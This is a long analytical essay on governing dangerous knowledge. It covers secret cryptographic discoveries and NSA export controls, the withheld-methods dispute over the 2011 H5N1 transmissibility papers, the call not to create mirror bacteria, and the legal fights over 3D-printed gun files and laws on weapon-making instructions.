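In March 1980 Inman told Congress that none of the ideas academics had published so far was new to the government. He was almost certainly right about public-key cryptography. In December 1997 Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, revealed that its staff had invented it first. A second case became public in 1994, when Don Coppersmith of IBM wrote that his company had known about differential cryptanalysis for twenty years. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and using the differences in the output to work out the key.

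| Idea | Secret discovery | Publication | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption in principle | James Ellis, GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| The method later known as RSA | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, August 1977 | 3 years 9 months |
| Key exchange over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
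| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The British case suggests the principle was harder to find than the method. Cocks heard about Ellis's idea almost four years after Ellis had it, and worked out a method in an evening. The MIT group found the same method within about five months of the Stanford paper. Once people knew what to look for, keeping the method secret could delay others by only months.

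GCHQ also had the principle to itself for less time than the publication dates suggest. Merkle devised a form of public-key exchange as a Berkeley student in 1974, less than five years after Ellis, but his paper did not appear until 1978. GCHQ gained little from its lead because it considered the methods impractical and did not use them. It kept its work secret for twenty years after the same ideas became public. This secrecy protected no technique and denied the inventors credit, and Ellis died a month before the announcement.

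Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret far longer and was more useful to its holders. IBM found it while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and strengthened the cipher against it. The government adopted DES in 1977 for unclassified data. An IBM designer told a government workshop in the 1970s that the company had inadvertently used classified design principles, and that the NSA had asked the company not to reveal them. When Biham and Shamir later applied the attack to the full DES, they needed about 140 trillion chosen messages, far too many to be practical. Japan's FEAL, published in 1987, proved very weak against the attack, as did Merkle's Khafre, which the NSA had tried to keep out of print.

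Keeping the technique secret let the NSA attack ciphers whose designers did not know about it, while DES users were protected without knowing why. It also left civilians who relied on the weaker ciphers exposed. The secrecy fed a suspicion that the NSA had built a hidden weakness into DES, although the agency had helped to protect the cipher against this technique. The NSA did weaken DES by persuading IBM to shorten the key. According to Stanford Magazine, the agency wanted to cut it from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

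Neither interval is a reliable estimate of how long a cryptographic secret normally lasts. If rediscovery happens at a constant rate, a single wait of 16 years is statistically consistent with any average from about four years to several hundred. The rate was not constant, because the number of academic cryptographers grew a great deal between 1974 and 1990. The dates also show only when someone published. If another country's codebreakers had found differential cryptanalysis in 1980, for example, they would have had good reason to keep it secret.

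### Delay, cost and the harm that officials predicted

The voluntary review and the secrecy orders delayed very little. In the 1990s, the export rules probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products by several years. They could not keep the methods from a foreign government with competent mathematicians, because the books and papers were public.

Inman later concluded that the harm had been smaller than he had feared. He told Stanford Magazine that the new methods spread much more slowly than he had expected, so foreigners encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had projected. Outside governments, he said, "there was no demand". American sales of encryption devices abroad came to only $1.8 million in fiscal 1979, while he was director, which fits his account. Hellman added that people who do use strong encryption often make mistakes that let an intelligence agency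 in.

This is good evidence against the urgent warnings of 1979, though it comes from one former director's memory, and the agency's losses are still secret. It is weaker evidence that controls were unnecessary, because export rules were in force for most of the period in which encryption spread slowly and may have helped to slow it. By 2014, Inman no longer defended his old priorities. Asked that year whether he would make the same decisions again, he said that he would have been interested in how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies as well as the government. He gave the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the damage that poor security in private industry can do.

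Some of the harm from the export limits outlasted them. To sell abroad in the 1990s, software makers had built in deliberately weak "export-grade" keys, as the limits required, and many never removed them. In March 2015, fifteen years after the limits ended, researchers showed that an attacker could force connections between many browsers and about a third of encrypted websites to use these keys, and could then break one for about $100 of rented computing time.

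## Bird flu experiments and the publication of dangerous biology

In the 1970s, cryptographers faced the NSA, which knew their subject well enough to recognise a dangerous result. Biologists had no equivalent agency, and no law made their discoveries secret as soon as they were made. When US officials decided in late 2011 that two papers on bird flu should be published without their methods, they could request this but not require it.

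### What the two groups set out to learn

The papers were about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It had been infecting people since 1997 without spreading from person to person. Some virologists took this as a sign that it could not, while others thought it might.

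Two groups tested this, both with US government money. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each altered the virus to see whether it could then pass through the air between ferrets, a common model for human flu, and found that it could. Both groups hoped that knowing which changes mattered would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in birds before it reached people.

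Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the experiment "stupid" and the outcome "very bad news". By then he had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent one to *Nature*. The announcement revealed that such a virus was possible, so officials could now protect only the instructions for making it.

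### The request to withhold methods

Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on research that could be misused. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. Members also worried that other laboratories might repeat the work and have an accident, but at first this was a secondary concern.

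Under the board's plan, selected scientists with a legitimate need would still receive the full papers, including the methods. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after researchers had submitted them to a journal.

In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, declared a 60-day moratorium on experiments of this kind. It stopped the research but did not affect the two finished papers. The pause ended up lasting a year. CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* reports that 40 researchers declared it over in January 2013, though those who depended on American money had to wait for new funding rules.

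### Why redaction was hard

The plan required sharing the methods with flu laboratories and health ministries around the world, especially where H5N1 was circulating, while keeping them from everyone else, but American law provided no way to do this.

Classification would have limited the papers to people with US security clearances, which would have shut out most of the scientists who needed them, including Fouchier's own group. The government also probably lacked the authority to classify the work, because the ordinary rules exempt basic research with no clear relation to national security.

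American export rules exempt research results that the authors intend to publish. If the authors agreed to withhold their methods, those methods could lose the exemption, and sending them to a laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt might then require a licence. Any copy held by a federal agency might also be obtainable under the Freedom of Information Act, since none of the Act's exemptions clearly covered unclassified biology.

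This gap was largely deliberate. In 1982 Bobby Ray Inman, by then at the CIA, warned scientists that the Soviet Union was exploiting open American research. A National Academies panel concluded that universities accounted for very little of the loss. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control over government-funded fundamental research, the government must use classification. Otherwise, officials may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it unless a statute allows them to.

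The directive protects researchers from the vague pressure that George Davida and Leonard Adleman experienced. It also rules out most intermediate arrangements, because a result is either classified or unrestricted. This approach works well when officials can identify sensitive work in advance and put it in a secret laboratory. But the H5N1 results came out of open laboratories, and journal editors and reviewers already had the manuscripts by the time anyone proposed restricting them.

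### The reversal

A panel that the World Health Organization (WHO) convened in February 2012 rejected redaction and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The WHO feared that the dispute over withholding results would undermine a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu viruses in return for a share of the benefits, such as vaccines. A government that hands over samples and is then refused the findings has little reason to send more.

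MDedge reported that Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both groups, asked the board to reconsider in light of new data. The authors revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

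Fouchier's revised text made clear that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, so the result was less alarming than his remarks in Malta had suggested. The board now thought that neither paper would immediately enable misuse, and had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. It had also learned that its plan for selective access would not work, and urged the government to create a way to share sensitive results with a limited group.

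With that option gone, the board had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the methods from everyone, including people who could use them for defence. Its vote is therefore weak evidence that members had come to think the details were harmless. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained two weeks later that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

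*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The request to withhold methods had delayed the papers by roughly half a year. No misuse of either has come to light, but that would probably be true even if publication had raised the risk somewhat. Few people have the skill and the laboratory for such work, and fewer still would want to misuse it. The benefit of publication is also hard to measure. Critics pointed out that many countries with H5N1 were not sequencing viruses quickly enough to act on a list of warning signs.

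### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed an export licence. European Union rules on dual-use exports require one to send "technology" for listed pathogens outside the Union, and H5N1 was on the list. The Dutch government decided that sending the revised manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, was an export. Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest. The government granted it within days, in late April 2012.

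Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, because it did not want a precedent under which virologists would need a licence to publish. The centre relied on the rules' exemptions for "basic scientific research" and information already "in the public domain". In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that the research was not basic, because making a virus transmissible through the air was a practical aim. It also held that the paper was not in the public domain, because the researchers had chosen and combined known techniques in a way that produced something new. Judge Warren had used much the same argument against Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb.

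The ruling on basic research seems strained. Almost every experiment has a practical aim if that means trying to make something happen, and Fouchier's purpose was to find out whether the virus could change in this way. The public-domain exemption cannot help a scientist with a new result, because a paper becomes public only by publication, which is the step that requires the licence.

In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, because the centre had received the licence it asked for. The court did not decide whether the government had been entitled to require one, so the dispute ended, like the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases, without a higher court answering the main question. The European Union rewrote its export rules in 2021 and kept both exemptions.

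The licence did not keep the methods secret, because the Dutch government approved the whole paper. But the licensing requirement gave Dutch officials a legal power to stop the publication of unclassified research, which American officials lacked.

### From reviewing papers to refusing funds

The day before the board reversed itself, the White House issued a policy on dual-use research. It required federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. If an agency found a risk that it could not reduce in other ways, it could ask the authors to redact the work voluntarily, classify it or stop funding it. The first two options had just proved nearly useless. Later policies relied mainly on funding, which the government can withhold before anyone has produced a result.

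| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use research policy | Agencies review funded work on 15 pathogens and toxins |
| September 2014 | Institutional policy | Universities must identify and review such work too |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | No new money for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | The pause ends, and risky proposals need a special review |
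| May 2024 | Combined policy | One system covers both kinds of research and many more pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Agencies suspend suspect projects until a new policy is in place |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | A ban on federal funding replaces review for the most dangerous work |

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump signed the executive order the day before, amid a continuing dispute over whether the Covid-19 virus had come from a laboratory. The order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function" research, experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

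The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for research that produces, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if the work could also cause significant harm to society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible and changing the range of hosts it can infect, so the policy would almost certainly bar both H5N1 experiments. If such an outcome is only possible, an independent board must first review the proposal. Researchers and universities that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

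Earlier policies applied to lists of pathogens. The new one covers any agent and relies on researchers to judge the risk, which closes an obvious loophole but makes it harder to tell which research it covers. According to a footnote, some of the research will help produce medicines and vaccines, and this benefit "should be weighed" against the harm. The ban therefore still depends partly on weighing risks against benefits, the approach it was supposed to replace.

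Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes him alongside the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who believes the policy is meant to frighten people away from infectious-disease research in general. The 2025 suspensions give some support to the worry about overreach, since about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology also objected that the ban would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

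The policy mostly makes suggestions about publication, such as that journals "could consider" stricter review of such papers. But researchers have to consider informational risks when they apply for funding, and an information hazard can count against a project. A grant can also require safeguards, such as telling a publisher about the risks before submitting a manuscript. A scientist who accepts those terms has agreed to limits that officials could hardly impose afterwards under NSDD-189. The policy still doesn't create the formal channel for sharing withheld methods with selected scientists that the board asked for in 2012.

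Privately funded research remains largely outside the ban, and according to the policy, stopping it would take new legislation. Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, but the policy applies once someone proposes to make a dangerous agent designed by computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new group will monitor AI in biology instead.

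One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline either passed on 17 November 2026 or falls on 16 January 2027. The *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, states that the suspended projects will remain paused until NIH has set its own requirements.

### The call not to create mirror bacteria

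Every control on the H5N1 papers came after the experiments. In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to act much earlier, asking the world in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) not to create a kind of organism that nobody yet knew how to make.

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and other researchers are trying to assemble ordinary living cells from non-living parts. If both efforts succeed, someone could combine them to make a bacterium in which every such molecule is reversed.

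Some of the 38 had wanted to do this. At a workshop for the US National Science Foundation in 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists picked mirror bacteria as an exciting idea to fund. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), an article for MIT Technology Review, describes how opinion changed. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had begun to suspect that nobody had properly examined the danger. In February 2022 he told the Stanford microbiologist David Relman about his worries, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted immunologists and ecologists with the same hope. None of them could find a flaw in Esvelt's reasoning, and the group grew to include Kate Adamala, who had shared an early grant for the research.

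Immune systems detect bacteria largely through molecules that fit a particular handedness, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium or miss it. Viruses that infect bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. It could still grow, because some nutrients have no handedness. For these reasons, Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

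They did not think containment would solve the problem. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but once the bacterium existed, another laboratory could remove that safeguard fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people, but nobody could treat all the world's forests and wildlife. The expected benefits were small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

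Under the proposal, funders and governments would not support or permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. Nobody would make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and authorities would consider monitoring sales of the chemical ingredients. Work on individual mirror molecules would continue without new restrictions.

The group did the opposite of what Leo Szilard attempted in 1939. It published a 299-page technical report along with the article, and briefed governments and the United Nations. Publicity is risky because a malicious reader could learn from it that mirror bacteria might be worth pursuing. But chemists had already published a warning about the danger in 1992, and the obstacles are still so large that a reader could do little with the idea. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* concludes that secrecy would be infeasible and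 destabilising, because the materials and skills are spread around the world and prevention needs the cooperation of rivals such as China.

### Objections to the call

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wrote the most detailed reply, which stressed how far away mirror life is (Zhu 2025). His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest so far. The group has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the structure cells use to build proteins, and is still years from finishing. A mirror bacterium would need hundreds to thousands of components, correctly folded and assembled, and nobody has built even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts.

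Adamala and colleagues also thought mirror life was at least a decade away, so the disagreement is mainly about when to act. Zhu argues that if such distant possibilities justify a moratorium on basic research, the same reasoning would restrict much of physics, chemistry and computer science. He proposes revisiting the question when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. Governments would still have time to make rules then, because a mirror version would be much harder to build.

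A checkpoint avoids restricting work that may never become dangerous, but it assumes that governments would notice the milestone and act before the next step. The American record is not encouraging, since officials took over fourteen months to replace an existing policy. A ban on deliberately creating mirror bacteria would disrupt little research today, because no group is known to be trying to create them.

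Zhu is more justified in worrying that the restrictions will spread. The original call did not propose restricting mirror molecules, but Adamala and others now see the mirror ribosome as the natural place to stop, because a living mirror cell might follow quickly from it. Stopping there would end Zhu's project, which he thinks could greatly speed up drug discovery. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 call and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that a line should not sit "just before the final bad outcome", since even a small breach would then be dangerous. He also wants the line to allow useful research.

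Other critics doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and to common antibiotics that do not depend on handedness. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. The immunologist Timothy Hand, another signatory, sees the problem arising earlier, in the cells that must detect an invader before the body makes antibodies. Perrin's point about antibiotics gives good reason to think doctors could treat some patients, but it does not address the concern about crops and wild animals.

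Nobody can settle the matter by testing a mirror bacterium without first creating one. But researchers can expose immune cells to mirror molecules and check which antibiotics should work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, is offering grants for such studies.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The call influenced funders and international bodies despite opposition. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not fund research leading to them. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, widening the range of people who might try.

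The US policy of July 2026 went further by banning federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The ban is in a one-sentence footnote that does not mention ribosomes, mirror genomes or sales of ingredients. Proposals for stronger measures include a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the length of mirror DNA that companies may sell.

Some researchers are also preparing in case prevention fails. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror life. Adamala and colleagues had asked for research on detection, on condition that nobody make a mirror bacterium to do it.

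## Files for 3D-printed guns and the law on published instructions

A file for a 3D-printed gun leaves much less for the reader to do than the H5N1 papers, whose experiments few readers could have repeated. A 3D printer builds an object from thin layers of material, usually plastic, under computer control. A designer draws the part in a computer-aided design (CAD) file, and software converts the drawing into movements for a particular printer. Unlike the TEA laser's circuit diagram, a printable file specifies every dimension. The printer reproduces those dimensions, so the person who downloads the file does not have to measure, cut or drill. Much of a gunsmith's tacit knowledge lies in those tasks.

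A file for a 3D-printed gun is much closer to the finished object than a written recipe is, and it gets closer as printers improve. But printers still need adjusting, plastics differ in strength, and someone has to assemble the parts and get ammunition elsewhere.

Gun files also differ from the hydrogen bomb article in that they reveal no secret principle. People have known how guns work for centuries, and US federal law generally lets people make a gun for their own use. The files make this easier for people with no training, and the guns they make have no serial numbers and require no background checks.

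### The Liberator

Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, founded Defense Distributed in 2012 to publish gun designs that anyone could print. In May 2013 it posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The Liberator "is not, by any metric, a good gun", according to Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules*.

Within days the State Department wrote to the company under the same arms export rules that had covered encryption. According to the letter, which Lawfare quotes, the files might be controlled technical data, and disclosing such data to a foreigner counts as an export. Foreigners anywhere can read a public website, so posting the files on one could count as an export. The department asked the company to submit the files for an official ruling and to treat them as controlled in the meantime, and the company took them down.

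People had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in about two days. Copies spread to file-sharing sites, and *The Right to Share Arms?*, a law journal article, notes that they remain freely available. The department could make one company stop publishing but could not recall the copies, and the same problem arises with open-weight AI models.

The official ruling, which took about two years, put the Liberator files under export control. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech. The trial judge refused to suspend the rules during the case, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit (2016), a federal appeals court, upheld that refusal by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that waiting would only delay the company if it eventually won, but nobody could get the files back if it published them and then lost.

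Judge Warren had made much the same comparison in the *Progressive* case. The comparison was weak for the Liberator, because its files had been circulating for three years, but stronger for the unpublished designs that the company also wanted to post. The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech, although Popular Science's headline suggested otherwise.

### The settlement and the move to the Commerce Department

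In April 2018 the government was still telling the court that printed weapons posed "unique threats to world peace". Later that month it agreed to settle, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). The State Department would temporarily change the Munitions List so that the files could be distributed immediately, give the company a letter authorising publication, and permanently remove such files from the list.

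Defense Distributed put its files back online in late July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, and on 31 July a judge blocked the temporary change. The company took the files down again and began mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November 2019 the judge set the change aside, finding that the department had not properly explained why its earlier fears no longer applied.

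The government had meanwhile been preparing permanent rules to move the files from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, and it issued them in January 2020. Twenty-two states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the move that March. According to Courthouse News Service, an appeals court overturned the order in April 2021, concluding that courts had no authority to review the change. The Commerce Department took control on 26 May 2021.

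The states overstated the move's effect when they argued that it "would effectively deregulate" the files, a phrase quoted in Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*. Under the rule described in the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), anyone who wants to post certain gun files online needs a licence first. The requirement covers files that software can turn, with little or no further work, into code for producing a complete firearm or its frame or receiver, the main body that US law treats as the gun itself. This is unusually strict, because public information is normally exempt. But the requirement does not cover files for other gun parts, or drawings that still need substantial work.

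The rule is a reasonable way to separate ideas from near-finished products. Its practical effect is less clear, because the government can enforce it only against publishers it can identify and reach. Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020 with encrypted transfers, and it screens out customers abroad, but many other designers publish anonymously.

### New Jersey's law and the question of speech

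In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to give such a file to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part, whatever the distributor's purpose. A conviction normally carries five to ten years in prison. Because of the law, Defense Distributed, its main target, now excludes unlicensed New Jersey residents, but they can still find the same designs elsewhere.

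Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the state's actions in court. The parties spent much of the next eight years disputing whether a court in Texas or New Jersey should hear the case. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled unanimously for the state. Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026) reprints the opinion.

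The company argued that all computer code is speech, relying on the Bernstein and Junger encryption cases. The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment covers code only when the use that a law restricts involves expressing ideas. Judges have to consider

- the technical nature of the code,
- how people use it,
- who is communicating with whom, or with what machine,
- the purpose of the code, and
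- what, if anything, it communicates.

In Junger's case, an appeals court had compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The Third Circuit rejected the comparison because a score has no purely functional use. It preferred a comparison to an aeronautical chart, which conveys information but which courts have treated as a product because pilots rely on it much as they rely on a compass. The court also borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that the Constitution does not protect robbing a bank, even though doing so may be an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one.

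The comparison with the chart works well when someone downloads a gun file and prints it without understanding it, but less well when another designer studies the file to see how a part works. New Jersey's law forbids sending the file to either of them unless they have a licence.

The court did not decide whether the company's files are speech. It dismissed the case because the complaint had not explained what each type of file did or conveyed, or which files the law covered. Some were plain-text notes about gun laws, and New Jersey had not banned those notes. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these details, but it declined. Everytown Law, a group that supported New Jersey in court, therefore claims too much in its title *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*, and a publisher with a better complaint could still win.

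In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) says the appeals courts disagree about the order of the legal analysis. Under the ruling in Junger's case, the First Amendment covers code that communicates from the start, and the code's function matters only when a court asks whether the government has justified the restriction. Under the Third Circuit's test, the publisher must first prove that the code expresses something. The company says its files are "mere information stores" that do nothing until a person supplies software, equipment, materials and judgment.

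The order determines who has to produce evidence first, but it may not change the result. In a 2001 case about software that unlocked DVDs, another appeals court treated the code as speech but still upheld the ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at what the code made a computer do. New Jersey could make a similar argument.

New Jersey at first chose not to answer the petition. On 24 September the Supreme Court asked for a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). By early December the justices had not decided whether to hear the case. The petition also raises the dispute over Texas and New Jersey, so they could hear the case without answering the question about code.

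### Printed guns in crime

Nobody has a national count of printed guns used in crime. The federal figures cover all "privately made" guns, including those assembled from kits of nearly finished factory parts. Police reported recovering about 1,600 such guns in crimes in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023, according to PBS's *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*. Part of the increase probably reflects better reporting, since police have learned to recognise these guns.

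In California, by contrast, recoveries of guns without serial numbers fell by 17% in 2025 and were 37% below their 2021 level, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). The state and the federal government both tightened their rules on kits in 2022, which may explain much of the fall. Printed guns could have become more common even as the total fell.

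More direct evidence comes from the gun-control group Everytown, which collected figures from about twenty American cities. Police there recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, though the cities are not a random sample. In the best-known case, the 2024 killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York, police say the killer probably used a printed gun.

These counts also don't measure how many crimes the files made possible. An American who wants a gun for a crime has many other ways to get one, so some of these offenders would have used a different weapon. The files probably matter more to people who would fail a background check and to people in countries where guns are scarce.

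### Printers that refuse to print guns

Because files are easy to copy, some states have turned to regulating the printers. *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, a law review article, counts seventeen states that regulate or ban printed guns. In May 2026 New York became the first state to pass a law that would require printers to block the printing of guns. California followed in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill on "printing blocking technology", listed in *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026).

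The printer, or its software, would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts and reject anything too similar. Under the June version of California's bill, sellers could offer a printer only if its manufacturer had attested that the printer contains this technology (summarised in California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026).

No suitable standard exists yet. Fortune (2026) reported that New York's requirement cannot begin before 2029, and will start later if an expert panel finds that the technology is not feasible. In California, the standards body ASTM has to act first. The state's justice department then has two years to adopt performance standards, and manufacturers get more time after that, according to *Leading the Way* by Moms Demand Action, which campaigned for the bill.

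Gun parts are hard for software to detect because many look like ordinary tubes, brackets and springs. If the software blocks only close matches to gun parts, small changes to a design will defeat it, and if it blocks loose matches, it will also block harmless objects. Suppose that one print job in 100,000 is a gun part and that the software catches every one, but also wrongly blocks one harmless job in 1,000. It would then block about 100 harmless jobs for each gun part, so even a fairly accurate detector could annoy many people who print toys and spare parts.

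The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed the bill, considers the requirement impossible to implement and a threat to privacy and speech. EFF's *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) also describes printing guns as rare, impractical and already illegal. The strength of the privacy objection depends on the printer's design, since a printer that checks files itself reveals less than one that sends them to a company's server. Older printers would keep working. The likeliest benefit of blocking is stopping casual users with new consumer machines, though skilled and determined users would probably find a way around it.

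### American and British laws on dangerous instructions

The main US criminal statute on weapon-making instructions, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), covers explosives, "destructive devices" such as grenades, and weapons of mass destruction, but not ordinary guns. Congress passed it in 1999. Under the statute, it is a crime to teach someone to make or use one of these weapons, or to distribute information on how to do so, with the intent that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give a particular person such teaching or information knowing that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is twenty years.

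Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is fifteen years. The information can concern any sort of weapon, and British prosecutors have used the section against people who held manuals for printed guns.

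A defendant under section 58 can plead a reasonable excuse. Once there is evidence of one, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Act expressly accepts journalism and academic research as excuses. It also accepts that a person did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained the kind of information the section covers.

| Law | Forbidden act | What the offence turns on |
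|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's law on gun files | Distributing a file | Whether the recipient is a licensed or registered manufacturer |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching or distributing | Intent that someone commit a violent crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans one |
| Section 58 | Collecting, possessing or viewing | Whether the reader has a reasonable excuse |

Suppose a student reads about a bombing, out of curiosity downloads a manual on making explosives, and keeps it without showing it to anyone. The student has not broken 842(p) in the United States, because it does not cover reading or possession, but may have committed an offence in England. The prosecution there would have to prove that the student knew what kind of document it was, but not that the student planned to do anything with it. A jury might then have to decide whether curiosity was a reasonable excuse.

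British courts do not accept that defence automatically. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the case of a mentally ill prisoner who had collected information on explosives and said he had done it to annoy the prison staff. The judges held that this could not be a reasonable excuse, even if it was true.

The British rule lets police act before an attack, when a suspect's plans may be impossible to prove. In doing so, it exposes people with no violent plans to prosecution and leaves much to the judgment of prosecutors and juries. The American rule protects curious readers, but it does not cover a publisher who posts a bomb manual publicly and does not care who uses it.

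Intent is hard to prove against such a publisher, as one civil case suggests. A man murdered three people by following a manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued its publisher. In 1997 an appeals court let the suit go ahead, but the publisher had conceded for the sake of argument that it intended to help criminals, which few publishers would do.

Some legislators have tried to apply the same test to gun files. A Colorado bill would restrict possessing and distributing them when prosecutors can prove intent, according to 3D Printing Industry. Such a law would probably survive a free-speech challenge more easily than New Jersey's. But it might not cover Defense Distributed, which publishes its files on principle for anyone the law allows to have them.

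## AI models that design molecules, proteins and genomes

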